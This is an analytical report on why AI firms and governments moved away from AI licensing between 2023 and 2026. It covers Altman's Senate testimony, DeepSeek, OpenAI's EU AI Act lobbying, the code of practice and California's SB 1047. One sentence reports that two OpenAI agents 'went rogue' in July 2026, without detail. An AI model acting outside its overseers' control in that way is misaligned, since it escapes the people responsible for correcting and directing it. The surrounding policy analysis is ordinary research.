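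Public officials have given fewer explanations for their changes in position. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed a major state AI law in 2024 and supported a federal pause on such laws in 2025. Kraus reports the reversal but doesn't give his reasons. The Colorado law is mainly about discrimination, so his reversal is weak evidence of how he saw catastrophic risk. Kraus also quotes the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who found Europeans at the 2025 Munich Security Conference worried that their approach to regulation would leave them further behind. This is an outsider's account of a change in beliefs about the drawbacks of regulation.

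In May 2026 Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact, according to Moneywise. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then than it had. He explained what he had predicted, what had happened and how his view had changed, none of which he had explained when he gave up on licensing.

### DeepSeek and the race with China

A defender of the changed-belief view can reply that the belief that changed was about China, not the size of the risk. The Chinese company DeepSeek released two powerful models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and let anyone download them. Tim Fist told a congressional committee in 2025 that people had used DeepSeek's chatbot more than 800 million times in March alone. R1's release set off record losses in the shares of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

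At the May hearing, Altman said American models were the best in the world, but their lead was "not a huge amount of time". Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, added that China was catching up because a developer could "get a lot done" without the best chips.

This gave an honest supporter of licensing several reasons to reconsider:

- An American licence binds American firms. If anyone can download an equally capable Chinese model a few months later, the licence only delays the danger by those months.
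- OpenAI's 2023 scheme would have found dangerous projects partly by tracking computing power. DeepSeek reportedly spent far less than its American rivals, though the figures are disputed, and cheaper projects are harder to find.
- If careful firms hold back, a careless one may set the pace. Altman told Anderson that people who met AI with fear would lose out to others who used it to do better.

The DeepSeek explanation is the most persuasive version of the changed-belief account, because it doesn't require anyone to have decided that AI was safe. But R1 came out in January 2025, so it can't have caused the changes that came before it. France turned against binding rules in November 2023, and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024. That autumn, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for superhuman AI. DeepSeek may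 still have hardened positions in 2025.

The same news also led two firms to different conclusions. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the US government in March 2025 that America's lead was shrinking, The Decoder reported. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports. It pointed out that Nvidia's H20 chip was weak enough to sell to China legally but excelled at generating text, which developers do on a large scale when they train reasoning models such as R1. Anthropic also still wanted compulsory safety tests in the US.

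OpenAI used the shrinking lead mainly as an argument against state AI laws. It also urged the government to consider banning Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, according to MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025). A ban would have removed a cheap competitor as well as a security risk. DeepSeek had changed both OpenAI's incentives and its evidence at the same time, so it is very hard to tell which led the company to change its position.

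On stage at TED a month later, Altman seemed less alarmed. When Anderson asked how much DeepSeek had shaken him, he replied that its launch "didn't seem to impact" ChatGPT's growth. The emphasis was different from what OpenAI had told the government, but the two statements don't contradict each other, because a company can keep gaining users while its technical lead shrinks.

A closer race also strengthens the argument for limits that bind everyone. In 2023, OpenAI had proposed an international inspection body for a world with several capable developers, and DeepSeek's success brought that world closer. If OpenAI had changed only its view of China, it might have kept asking for such a body or explained why it had become hopeless. But its requests in March 2025 were mostly about keeping America ahead.

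### What this view predicts

If new evidence gave good reason to think AI was less dangerous, independent researchers with nothing to gain should have lowered their estimates of catastrophic risk between 2023 and 2025. If the case for licensing weakened but the evidence of danger did not, those estimates could have stayed the same while independent experts on regulation lost interest in licences.

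A firm's private conduct should match whichever of its beliefs changed. A firm that has only lost faith in regulators might even strengthen its own safeguards, because it no longer expects the government to provide any.

Public statements should also depend more on evidence than on pending bills. They should change after a surprising model, an accident or a failed safety test, whether or not legislators are about to vote. Expressed concern should rise as well as fall, since people who are reassured by years without a serious accident should be alarmed when one happens.

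Altman's statements in 2026 fit that last prediction. In July, after two OpenAI agents went rogue, he said he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). In September he told Axios (2026) that AI had "gone better than people thought" so far, but that caution was now "extremely warranted" because models were becoming superhuman in many abilities. But his July statement came three days before a White House deadline for an AI safety framework, so he may have been responding to the accident, the coming rules or both.

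## The case that the setting changed more than the speakers

OpenAI may have wanted much the same thing in 2025 as in 2023, and no one need have changed their beliefs or hidden their motives. On this view, the public heard a different message because companies that had always opposed strict rules became louder and the senators who invited Altman back wanted to talk about China.

### What OpenAI had exempted in 2023

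When OpenAI proposed an international inspectorate in May 2023, it also said that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". It thought the risks of existing systems were "commensurate with other Internet technologies", and it did not want rules for weak models to dilute the focus on far more powerful ones.

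Marcus, a critic of the industry, raised the problem of conflicting state rules before OpenAI came to prefer federal ones, so the industry did not invent it as an excuse. At the May 2023 hearing, he warned that companies might have to retrain expensive models because "Missouri and California have different rules" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). When Senator Cynthia Lummis asked Altman about a patchwork of state laws two years later, he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules, but said that "one Federal framework that is light touch" would be fine (Senate Commerce Committee).

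The question Altman answered with "disastrous" was also loaded. Senator Ted Cruz, the chairman, had just compared SB 1047 to a "California DMV for AI model registration", a reference to the state office that registers cars. He then asked how much it would harm America in the AI race to follow the EU and create a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process". Cruz didn't mention a threshold, so we can't tell from the answer whether Altman would also have rejected a licence for only the most dangerous models. Altman's explanation was mostly about limits on training data, infrastructure and products. A few minutes later, Senator Brian Schatz said that nobody on the Democratic side was proposing European-style pre-approval either.

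Altman's "yes" in 2023 was just as imprecise. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, asked whether "these tools you're creating" should require a licence. Altman said that OpenAI had been calling for this and began another sentence, "We think any", but Graham moved on before he finished. Altman may have been about to repeat the threshold from his opening statement. Graham was also the first person at the hearing to suggest that the agency should be able to revoke licences, and Altman then included that power in his own description of the agency.

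OpenAI never said where the threshold was, which weakens the consistency argument. Models were far stronger by May 2025, and Altman told the senators that programming had already become a very different job since his last visit. If the new models were still below the threshold, he could have said so. He also expected AGI within four years, and a government needs time to set up a new agency, so a consistent supporter of licensing would have had good reason to urge Congress to begin. As long as the threshold is undefined, OpenAI can reject any particular licence and still say it supports licensing in principle.

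Altman had several chances to clear this up. When he told Schatz that self-regulation was not enough, he compared AI to air travel, where passengers trust the plane without testing its safety themselves. But that trust depends partly on a form of pre-approval, because US regulators must certify an aircraft's design before an airline may fly it. In his written answers, Altman suggested that NIST could help harmonise countries' frameworks for managing the risks of frontier systems, and he called OpenAI's voluntary partnership with the US AI Safety Institute a good model. He did not mention a binding rule for models above any threshold.

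A month before the 2025 hearing, Chris Anderson asked Altman at TED whether he still wanted the agency he had proposed in 2023, and Altman said that licensing wasn't quite the right proposal. No senator asked him that question at the hearing. The consistency argument can explain the word "disastrous" but not Altman's answer to Anderson.

### The opponents of strict rules became louder

By the spring of 2024, IBM and Meta were leading a loosely coordinated lobbying campaign in Washington. Their allies included the chipmaker Nvidia, smaller AI start-ups, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Charles Koch, a libertarian billionaire who funds a large network of political groups. They presented AI as a business opportunity more than an existential danger, and argued that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

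Some important lawmakers softened their language at about the same time. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, said he was "freaked out" by frontier models and called for regulation. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he told Politico that fear of frontier models was not enough to legislate on and he would need to know "what is the threat or the harm". Jay Obernolte, the task force's Republican chair, called compulsory licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" and said that his colleagues had become more realistic. He still thought AI might do serious damage, though not through "an army of evil robots".

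Obernolte had spoken with IBM and its allies for months, but that doesn't prove they persuaded him. Lieu's request for a specific threat was also reasonable, since Altman himself had struggled to tell senators which capabilities should trigger a licence.

IBM's position had hardly changed. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, its witness, Montgomery, told Graham that the country did not need a new agency, though she conceded that some AI tools might "potentially" need a licence. She said IBM had for years been asking for rules on particular uses of AI. Senator Dick Durbin nevertheless called the hearing historic because he couldn't recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", and he included IBM in that description. Within a year, the company was leading the resistance to licences, with no obvious change in its policy.

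Other companies had barely taken part in the early debate. By September 2023, it included companies that sold chips to AI developers and had their own reasons to dislike limits on computing power. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, testified at a Senate hearing on AI that month, according to a transcript from Tech Policy Press.

New speakers can change an industry's average message. Suppose each company gets a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly it calls for binding rules. In the first year, four companies speak in public, with scores of 8, 8, 6 and 2. In the second year, four more join them, each with a score of 2.

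first year: (8 + 8 + 6 + 2) ÷ 4 = 6

second year: (24 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 8 = 4

The average falls by a third, although every company from the first year has kept its position. It can also fall without newcomers. If the original company with a score of 2 starts to speak three times as often as each of the others, the average statement scores 28 ÷ 6, or about 4.7. This is closer to the case of IBM and Meta, which were in the debate from the start but put more effort into it later.

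Suppose that eight companies speak in the second year, and that one of the original four has also dropped from 8 to 3. The average is then 27 ÷ 8, or about 3.4. The newcomers account for 2 points of the roughly 2.6-point fall, and the company that changed its position accounts for the rest. A journalist who looked only at the average would greatly overestimate how many companies had changed their minds.

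Following the same companies over time separates changes in their positions from changes in who was speaking. Anthropic and Meta changed their positions relatively little between 2023 and 2025, while OpenAI and Microsoft both stopped asking for licences. New speakers can therefore explain much of the impression that "the industry" turned against regulation, but not the change at OpenAI and Microsoft.

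### Two Senate hearings

Altman's two appearances were very different occasions. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), Cruz announced that the second would examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation and secure American dominance.

| | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence" | "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation" |
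| Committee | Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law | Full committee on commerce, science and transportation |
| Majority party | Democratic | Republican |
| Chair | Richard Blumenthal | Ted Cruz |
| Other witnesses | Montgomery of IBM; Marcus | Lisa Su of AMD; Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which runs data centres; Brad Smith of Microsoft |
| Common subjects | Elections, copyright, jobs, liability, a new agency | Energy, chips, exports, China, state laws |

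The first hearing focused less on catastrophe than its reputation suggests. The law firm Akin Gump (2023) summarised the senators' worries as intellectual property, disinformation, privacy, and economic and job security. Altman gave his best-known warning, that the technology could "go quite wrong", only after another witness, Marcus, had pressed him. Blumenthal had reminded Altman that he once called superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity's existence, suggested that he might have meant its effect on jobs, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Marcus then told the senators that Altman had never told them his worst fear, and that he didn't think it was employment.

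Nobody filled that role in 2025, when all four witnesses ran companies that profited from AI. Smith made the plainest reference to mass casualties when he said that export rules should prevent uses such as creating "the next pandemic". Senator Tim Sheehy joked that, despite his worries about Terminator and Skynet, he would sleep better now that he knew who was behind the wheel.

Cruz also told the witnesses what he wanted to hear. Before any of them spoke, he said many in the industry had "foolishly" supported government testing and guidance. Altman began by saying Cruz had inspired him to go off script. He told a story about his childhood computer and the spirit of American innovation, and said he did not want to live in Europe either. Goldman described the lawmakers as "largely friendly and deferential".

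Party alone does not explain the difference, since two Republicans were among the most alarmed senators at the 2023 hearing. Graham pushed harder than anyone for a licence, and Josh Hawley wondered whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. Neither sat on the committee that heard Altman in 2025, so the choice of committee may explain part of the change in tone.

If the setting were the whole explanation, Altman should have given similar answers whenever the same subject came up twice. Several did.

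| Subject | Altman in 2023 | Altman in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by outsiders | Independent audits are "very important" | Outside testers are "a critical part" of OpenAI's process |
| Factual errors | Users are "pretty sophisticated" about them | "Users are smart" |
| Social media | "This is not social media" | AI is "quite different than social media" |
| Lost jobs | The remedy requires "mostly action by government" | One of the most important steps is to give people AI tools early |
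| Copyright | Creators "deserve control over how their creations are used" | Existing law, including fair use, should stand |
| Official permission | Licences for models above a threshold | Prior approval would be "disastrous" |

Altman's answers on the first three subjects hardly changed. His 2025 remark that users had learned to cope with ChatGPT's mistakes is one of the better examples of a changed belief, but it is weaker evidence because he had already told senators much the same thing in May 2023. If he learned this from ChatGPT at all, he did so within six months of its release.

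The setting does less to explain the bottom half of the table. Copyright offers the clearest comparison because Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, raised it both times. In 2023 she asked Altman in person whether OpenAI would train its models on musicians' work without their consent, and he stressed the creators' rights. In 2025 she asked him in writing about OpenAI's claim to fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and he defended the doctrine. Her second question was more pointed, and a company's lawyers have more influence over a written reply, but the emphasis still changed with the same senator on the same subject. New rules on copyright or official permission could also have cost OpenAI a great deal.

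Lima-Strong, a reporter who heard the 2025 testimony, saw a "notable shift in posture" by Altman and some other industry leaders. That fairly describes what they said, but he was comparing answers to quite different questions.

### How much the US election explains

Cruz called AI a "sleeper issue" in the 2024 election and said, without citing polls, that Americans had wanted policies that favoured innovation. But an election can change AI policy even if hardly anyone bases their vote on it, because it decides who runs the agencies and chairs the committees. The 2024 election did change US policy, as the revocation of Biden's order showed.

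The election could also affect other governments, partly through pressure. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order that described tariffs and other measures against countries whose digital taxes or rules harmed American companies. Kraus suggests that foreign leaders who wanted to calm relations with Washington may have avoided AI policies that it disliked. This is plausible, but he doesn't quote any leader admitting this.

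The other was the need for agreement. A joint statement can usually go no further than its most reluctant signatory allows. Suppose seven governments each rate their concern about AI at 6 out of 10, and an election in one of them lowers its rating to 1. The average falls to about 5.3, but a statement that all seven must accept may express a concern of only 1. The G7's statement of June 2025, which never mentions safety, may therefore reflect the new American government's level of concern and reveal very little about that of the other six.

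The same reasoning does not hold for the Paris summit's statement. The United States refused to sign it, so the text did not have to be acceptable to Washington, yet it still left out the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had promised in Seoul. The organisers may have weakened the text in the hope of an American signature, but France had been planning a summit about opportunity since before the election.

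Other changes also began earlier. France's reversal on the AI Act came a year before the vote, and Lieu and Obernolte had softened their language by the spring of 2024. In July 2024 NATO revised its AI strategy to cover the risks of misuse and planned a programme to adopt new technologies rapidly. In its summary of the programme, published the following year, NATO accepted that speed brought "some acquisition and procedural risks". Even the Biden administration had sought to exempt private companies from the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which it signed in autumn 2024.

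Britain's July 2024 election should have pushed policy toward regulation, since Labour, which won, had promised a law on frontier AI developers. The change of government in London can't explain why that law was delayed, though the later change in Washington may have prolonged the delay.

Kraus traces much of the earlier shift to ChatGPT. Its release in late 2022 alarmed the public but also made companies afraid of missing out. Google's management declared a "code red", and Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI. Governments soon had AI companies of their own to protect. The alarm peaked at the Bletchley summit, while the commercial pressure kept growing.

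The election explains nearly all of the American government's change and probably a good part of the joint statements that followed. It explains little about France, and it is a poor explanation for OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, which came more than two months before the election.

### When suiting the audience becomes strategy

A speaker who fits the message to the audience is acting strategically, even if every sentence is true. Altman expressed two ideas at both hearings, that AI was dangerous and that America should lead, and he could have believed both each time. In 2023 he told the senators that US leadership was "critical". In 2025, when Senator John Fetterman asked him about the singularity, the idea that AI might improve itself beyond human understanding, he said that people had to approach it with "humility and some caution". The amount of time he gave to each idea changed between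 the two hearings.

A committee that hears only about energy and chips may still wrongly conclude that the head of OpenAI no longer worries about catastrophe. Cruz ended the 2025 hearing by asking the witnesses whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" for state AI laws or some other form of pre-emption, so the senators' beliefs about the danger mattered.

Looking at what speakers volunteer is one way to separate the effect of the setting from strategy. Altman chose what to say in his opening statements to the Senate, though not which questions he was asked. He used his 2023 statement to suggest licensing and his 2025 statement to praise American innovation and ask for infrastructure. In a smaller example, Schatz asked in writing whether OpenAI still maintained its commitments to the Biden administration, and Altman replied only that the company "continues to prioritize" safe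 development. Yet he plainly reaffirmed the Seoul commitments, which were not identified with a U.S. president. He may have thought these later commitments replaced the earlier ones, but a company that hoped to work with President Trump also had a reason not to reaffirm a promise to his predecessor.

Tech Brew reported in 2025 that even AI safety groups tended to make their case in terms of national security. Unlike the companies, these groups had no models to sell, and they had presumably not stopped worrying about AI, so their change in language is good evidence that a setting can change what people say without changing what they believe.

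Altman's statements in the spring of 2025 also partly support this case. He raised bioterrorism and runaway self-improving models at TED but mentioned neither to the Senate four weeks later. His fears are unlikely to have disappeared in between, so the simplest explanation is the change of audience. But that can't explain why he turned away from licensing at TED as well, where his interviewer was openly worried about the danger.

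## What firms sought while the EU AI Act was being written

OpenAI asked European officials for lighter rules eight months before Altman asked the US Senate for AI licensing. This makes the EU's AI Act the earliest law for which outsiders can compare what a frontier AI firm said publicly with what it requested privately.

### Why the "high risk" label mattered

*AI Act*, the European Commission's official guide to the law, explains with examples how the law sorts AI into four levels of risk. The law bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses credit, are legal but strictly regulated. The two lower levels carry few duties or none.

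This scheme suits a program that does only one thing. But a customer can use a general-purpose model to summarise a novel or to rank job applicants, and the model's maker may not know which. Legislators had to decide whether the strict duties, such as traceability and human oversight, should fall on the maker or on the customer who puts the model to a risky use.

According to Perrigo, Microsoft and Google had already lobbied for duties that depended on how a model was used. Suppose 1,000 businesses pay to use a model, and 20 of them screen job applicants with it. Under that approach, those 20 businesses would have to comply. If the duties applied to the model itself, its maker would have to comply even for the 980 customers who do nothing risky with it.

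### OpenAI's requests in 2022

In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, the employees feared the Act would class general-purpose systems as high risk. A Commission source told Perrigo that officials left the meeting thinking OpenAI, like other big technology companies, feared overregulation. The employees did not explicitly ask for lighter treatment or say what rules they would prefer.

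OpenAI did so that September in a seven-page paper for officials of the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but accepted that people could use the model, which preceded ChatGPT, in high-risk ways.

OpenAI objected mainly to a clause that France had proposed in June 2022. The clause exempted a maker that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless the maker had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI said this would encourage firms to "turn a blind eye". A firm could keep the exemption by not studying misuse, since studying it would turn up reasons to expect it. OpenAI proposed instead to exempt any maker that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took "reasonable mitigation measures".

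The objection was good, but the remedy suited OpenAI well because it closely matched what the company said it already did. OpenAI's wording would have exempted firms from the strictest duties on the basis of their safety work.

OpenAI also opposed a European Parliament amendment that would have labelled a system high risk if it generated text that could pass for a person's, as much of GPT-3's output could. It suggested relying instead on the Act's separate disclosure rules, which legislators could amend if necessary, and gave watermarks as an example of a suitable safeguard.

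OpenAI also made two narrower requests. The draft required a new assessment of a high-risk system after every "substantial modification", and OpenAI wanted to exempt changes that made a system safer, so that firms could fix problems quickly. It accepted that if such a change proved harmful, the firm should undo it and have the system reassessed. It also wanted to exempt minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting a job description or writing exam questions for a teacher to check.

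### The Parliament's text of June 2023

The Parliament adopted its version of the Act on 14 June 2023, before a final round of negotiations with the Council and the Commission. The Parliament had dropped the amendment on human-like text and earlier wording suggesting that general-purpose systems were inherently high risk. It had also added an exemption for AI that merely assists human decisions. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that this "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said of the dropped amendment, "They got what they asked for."

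The Parliament still regulated general-purpose models, creating a separate category for "foundation models", meaning powerful systems trained on large quantities of data. Their makers would have to assess risks, prevent the models from generating illegal content and disclose whether they had trained them on copyrighted material. OpenAI said it supported the new category, which carried fewer duties than the high-risk label.

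It is hard to know how much of this OpenAI caused. Microsoft and Google, which were much larger, wanted something similar, and ChatGPT had changed the debate since the paper. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says that the popularity of such systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. The legislators might have written separate rules for these systems regardless of what OpenAI asked for.

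OpenAI told Perrigo that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. If policymakers did request it, the paper looks more like an ordinary reply to a consultation than a secret campaign, though that doesn't change what OpenAI asked for in it.

### Altman's threat to leave Europe

On 24 May 2023, eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but could "cease operating" in the EU if it was unable to. He called the law "not inherently flawed". TIME reported that he mainly objected to the high-risk label, which the draft might have applied to ChatGPT and GPT-4. He told Reuters that the draft "would be overregulating", but that he had heard it was "going to get pulled back". On 26 May he tweeted that OpenAI had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls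 back threat to quit Europe over regulation*.

A threat that lasts two days commits a company to almost nothing, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would really have left. But it made the company's objection public, and anyone who followed the news could now see that Altman wanted licences for the most powerful models and fewer duties on the models he was already selling. The records that Perrigo published in June showed the detailed wording OpenAI had sought and how early its efforts had begun.

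### Whether the private and public positions conflicted

OpenAI's staff were already resisting strict duties in June 2022, eleven months before Altman proposed licensing. This timing is hard to reconcile with accounts in which the company welcomed regulation in 2023 and turned against it by 2025. President Trump's return and DeepSeek's success came more than two years after June 2022, so neither can explain the early resistance. Altman had stopped asking for licensing by 2025, but his general support for regulation had differed from his company's view of an actual law from the start.

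That gap could have an innocent explanation. GPT-3 was weak by later standards, and a firm can make such a request about present systems while fearing future ones. OpenAI drew this distinction publicly in May 2023, when it proposed exempting weaker models from licences and audits. The high-risk duties were also designed mainly for harms such as unfair hiring, not for catastrophes, so someone could sincerely consider them excessive for a text generator and still worry about superintelligence.

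Two details weaken this reading. By May 2023, Altman's objection covered GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, as well as GPT-3. More importantly, the exemption OpenAI proposed in 2022 had no capability limit, so it would have covered any later general-purpose model whose maker met the three conditions. Legislators meant the law to last for many years, so a company worried mostly about future systems had good reason to suggest a limit, as OpenAI did in its public proposal in 2023.

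Leufer thought the paper amounted to "trust us to self-regulate", which slightly overstates it, since OpenAI accepted disclosure rules and some reassessments. The paper is still good evidence that the company wanted to manage the misuse of its models largely by its own methods. It does little to show that Altman's fear of superintelligence was fake, because almost nothing in the dispute depended on that fear. France, which had proposed the clause OpenAI disliked, was itself arguing for self-regulation by November 2023.

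### Who signed the code of practice

The final Act replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models". *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) links the Act's narrower "systemic risk" class to high-impact capabilities. To help firms meet their duties, independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the makers of the most advanced models.

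OpenAI announced the next day that it would sign the code, becoming the second major AI company to do so after France's Mistral, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Google followed at the end of July but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, are not on the list.

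Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice. It called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signing the safety chapter fits Musk's record of warning about catastrophe and supporting SB 1047. Signing only that chapter also let xAI avoid the copyright commitments, although the company must still show in some other way that it obeys copyright law.

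Meta refused to sign any part of the code, though the Act still applied to it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created "legal uncertainties" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He also argued that it would throttle the development of AI in Europe. Meta's refusal did not reverse an earlier position, since it had never asked for licences.

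Signing the EU code of practice is only weak evidence that a company was concerned about safety. The Act's duties for general-purpose models were due to apply on 2 August 2025 whether or not a company signed, and *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company unconcerned about catastrophe might have signed for those benefits alone.

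OpenAI signed the code two months after Altman told the Senate that prior government approval would be "disastrous". The code doesn't require such approval, so the two positions are consistent. Signing also fits the strategic account, under which firms would cooperate with a rule once they could no longer stop it. OpenAI was asking for voluntary testing in the United States, where firms could still avoid binding federal rules.

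### Requests to delay and simplify the Act

Many of the companies that wanted a delay were not frontier firms. In July 2025, 44 large European businesses asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on the Act. In his post, quoted by TipRanks, Kaplan cited their letter and named Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP. These companies mostly use AI in their own products and services, so the high-risk duties mattered more to them than the rules for frontier models.

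Although Mistral was the first leading developer to back the EU's AI Code of Practice, it joined other European firms in asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. The Commission declined, but in November 2025 it proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

OpenAI made broader requests. In its first economic plan for Europe, published in 2025, chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane urged EU policymakers to "reset and rethink their current approach to regulating AI", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls on EU to Review, Simplify AI Rules*. The company wanted the EU to keep the rules that helped AI grow and revise those that did not. Under that test, a rule against a catastrophic risk could work as legislators intended and still be revised because it did not help AI grow.

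The second edition, OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (2026), came out in January, while the Parliament and the Council were considering the proposed delay. In it, Lehane welcomed the Commission's steps "to ease compliance timelines" for local companies and called for "continued discipline around regulatory simplification". He also pointed out that OpenAI had been the first American developer to sign the code. A delay to the high-risk rules would help OpenAI indirectly, because businesses that used its models for recruitment or credit decisions would have more time to prepare.

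The Commission also had a practical reason for the delay, so its length is not a reliable measure of the industry's influence. The Commission presented the changes as a way to boost Europe's competitiveness, but the law itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also mentions the late preparation of technical standards. Without those standards, many companies would have had to guess how to comply.

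The Parliament approved the changes in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). They took effect on 27 July. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argued that the EU had only given itself more time.

### The Act at the end of 2026

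| Part of the Act | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Original bans, such as social scoring | Since February 2025 |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | Since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| New transparency rules, including for AI-generated content | Since August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that creates non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027 |
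| High-risk rules for AI built into products | 2 August 2028 |

The EU has postponed the rules that OpenAI resisted in 2022 but has begun to enforce those that most closely match the warnings of 2023. These rules cover systemic risks including loss of control and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, according to Fortune (2026). The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

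In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), a post on the start of enforcement, OpenAI endorsed the Act's aim of helping people benefit from AI safely. It wrote that rules must be "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" and flexible enough to adapt. It also described its safety framework and the outside experts who test its models. OpenAI had given European officials a similar list of safeguards in 2022, but this time it was explaining how it complied with binding duties.

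The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them after hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their safety practices in response.

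In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) describes an open letter from the same month in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to enforce the rules in full. They warned that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check those claims, including claims about how much computing power a company has used.

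## What firms did about California's safety bills and state AI laws

California's SB 1047 is a better test of OpenAI's warnings about catastrophe than the company's dispute with the EU, which was largely about harms such as unfair hiring. The bill's duties on developers concerned only catastrophic harm and applied only to very expensive models, roughly the kind OpenAI had asked governments in 2023 to regulate. Companies also had to take a position while the outcome was open. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom did not announce his decision until late September.

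### What SB 1047 required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered existing large models that someone trained further at a cost of more than $10 million. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage; and comparable harm by a model acting with little human supervision.

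Before training a model, a developer had to set up protections against theft, be able to shut the model down completely, and publish a safety and security protocol, another name for a safety framework. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

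If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a repeat, plus any damages. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a violation before anyone came to harm.

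Under SB 1047, each developer would have assessed its own model and could have released it without a licence or pre-approval from the state. In that respect, the bill required less of OpenAI than Altman had proposed to the US Senate fifteen months before the company opposed the bill.

### Duties the firms had already accepted

Wiener argued that the bill asked large AI companies "to do what they've already committed to doing", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*. The table compares his claim with the promises firms made to the White House in July 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024.

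| Duty under SB 1047 | Earlier voluntary promise |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety protocol | Yes, in Seoul |
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | Yes, to the White House and in Seoul |
| Withhold a model that poses too great a risk | Yes, in Seoul, but each firm set its own thresholds |
| Protect the model from theft | Yes, to the White House |
| Be able to shut the model down completely | No |
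| Pay for a yearly audit of compliance | No, though firms had promised some outside testing of models |
| Report incidents to the state within 72 hours | No, though firms had promised to share information about risks |
| Let employees report dangers to the state | No |
| Face penalties and damages | No |

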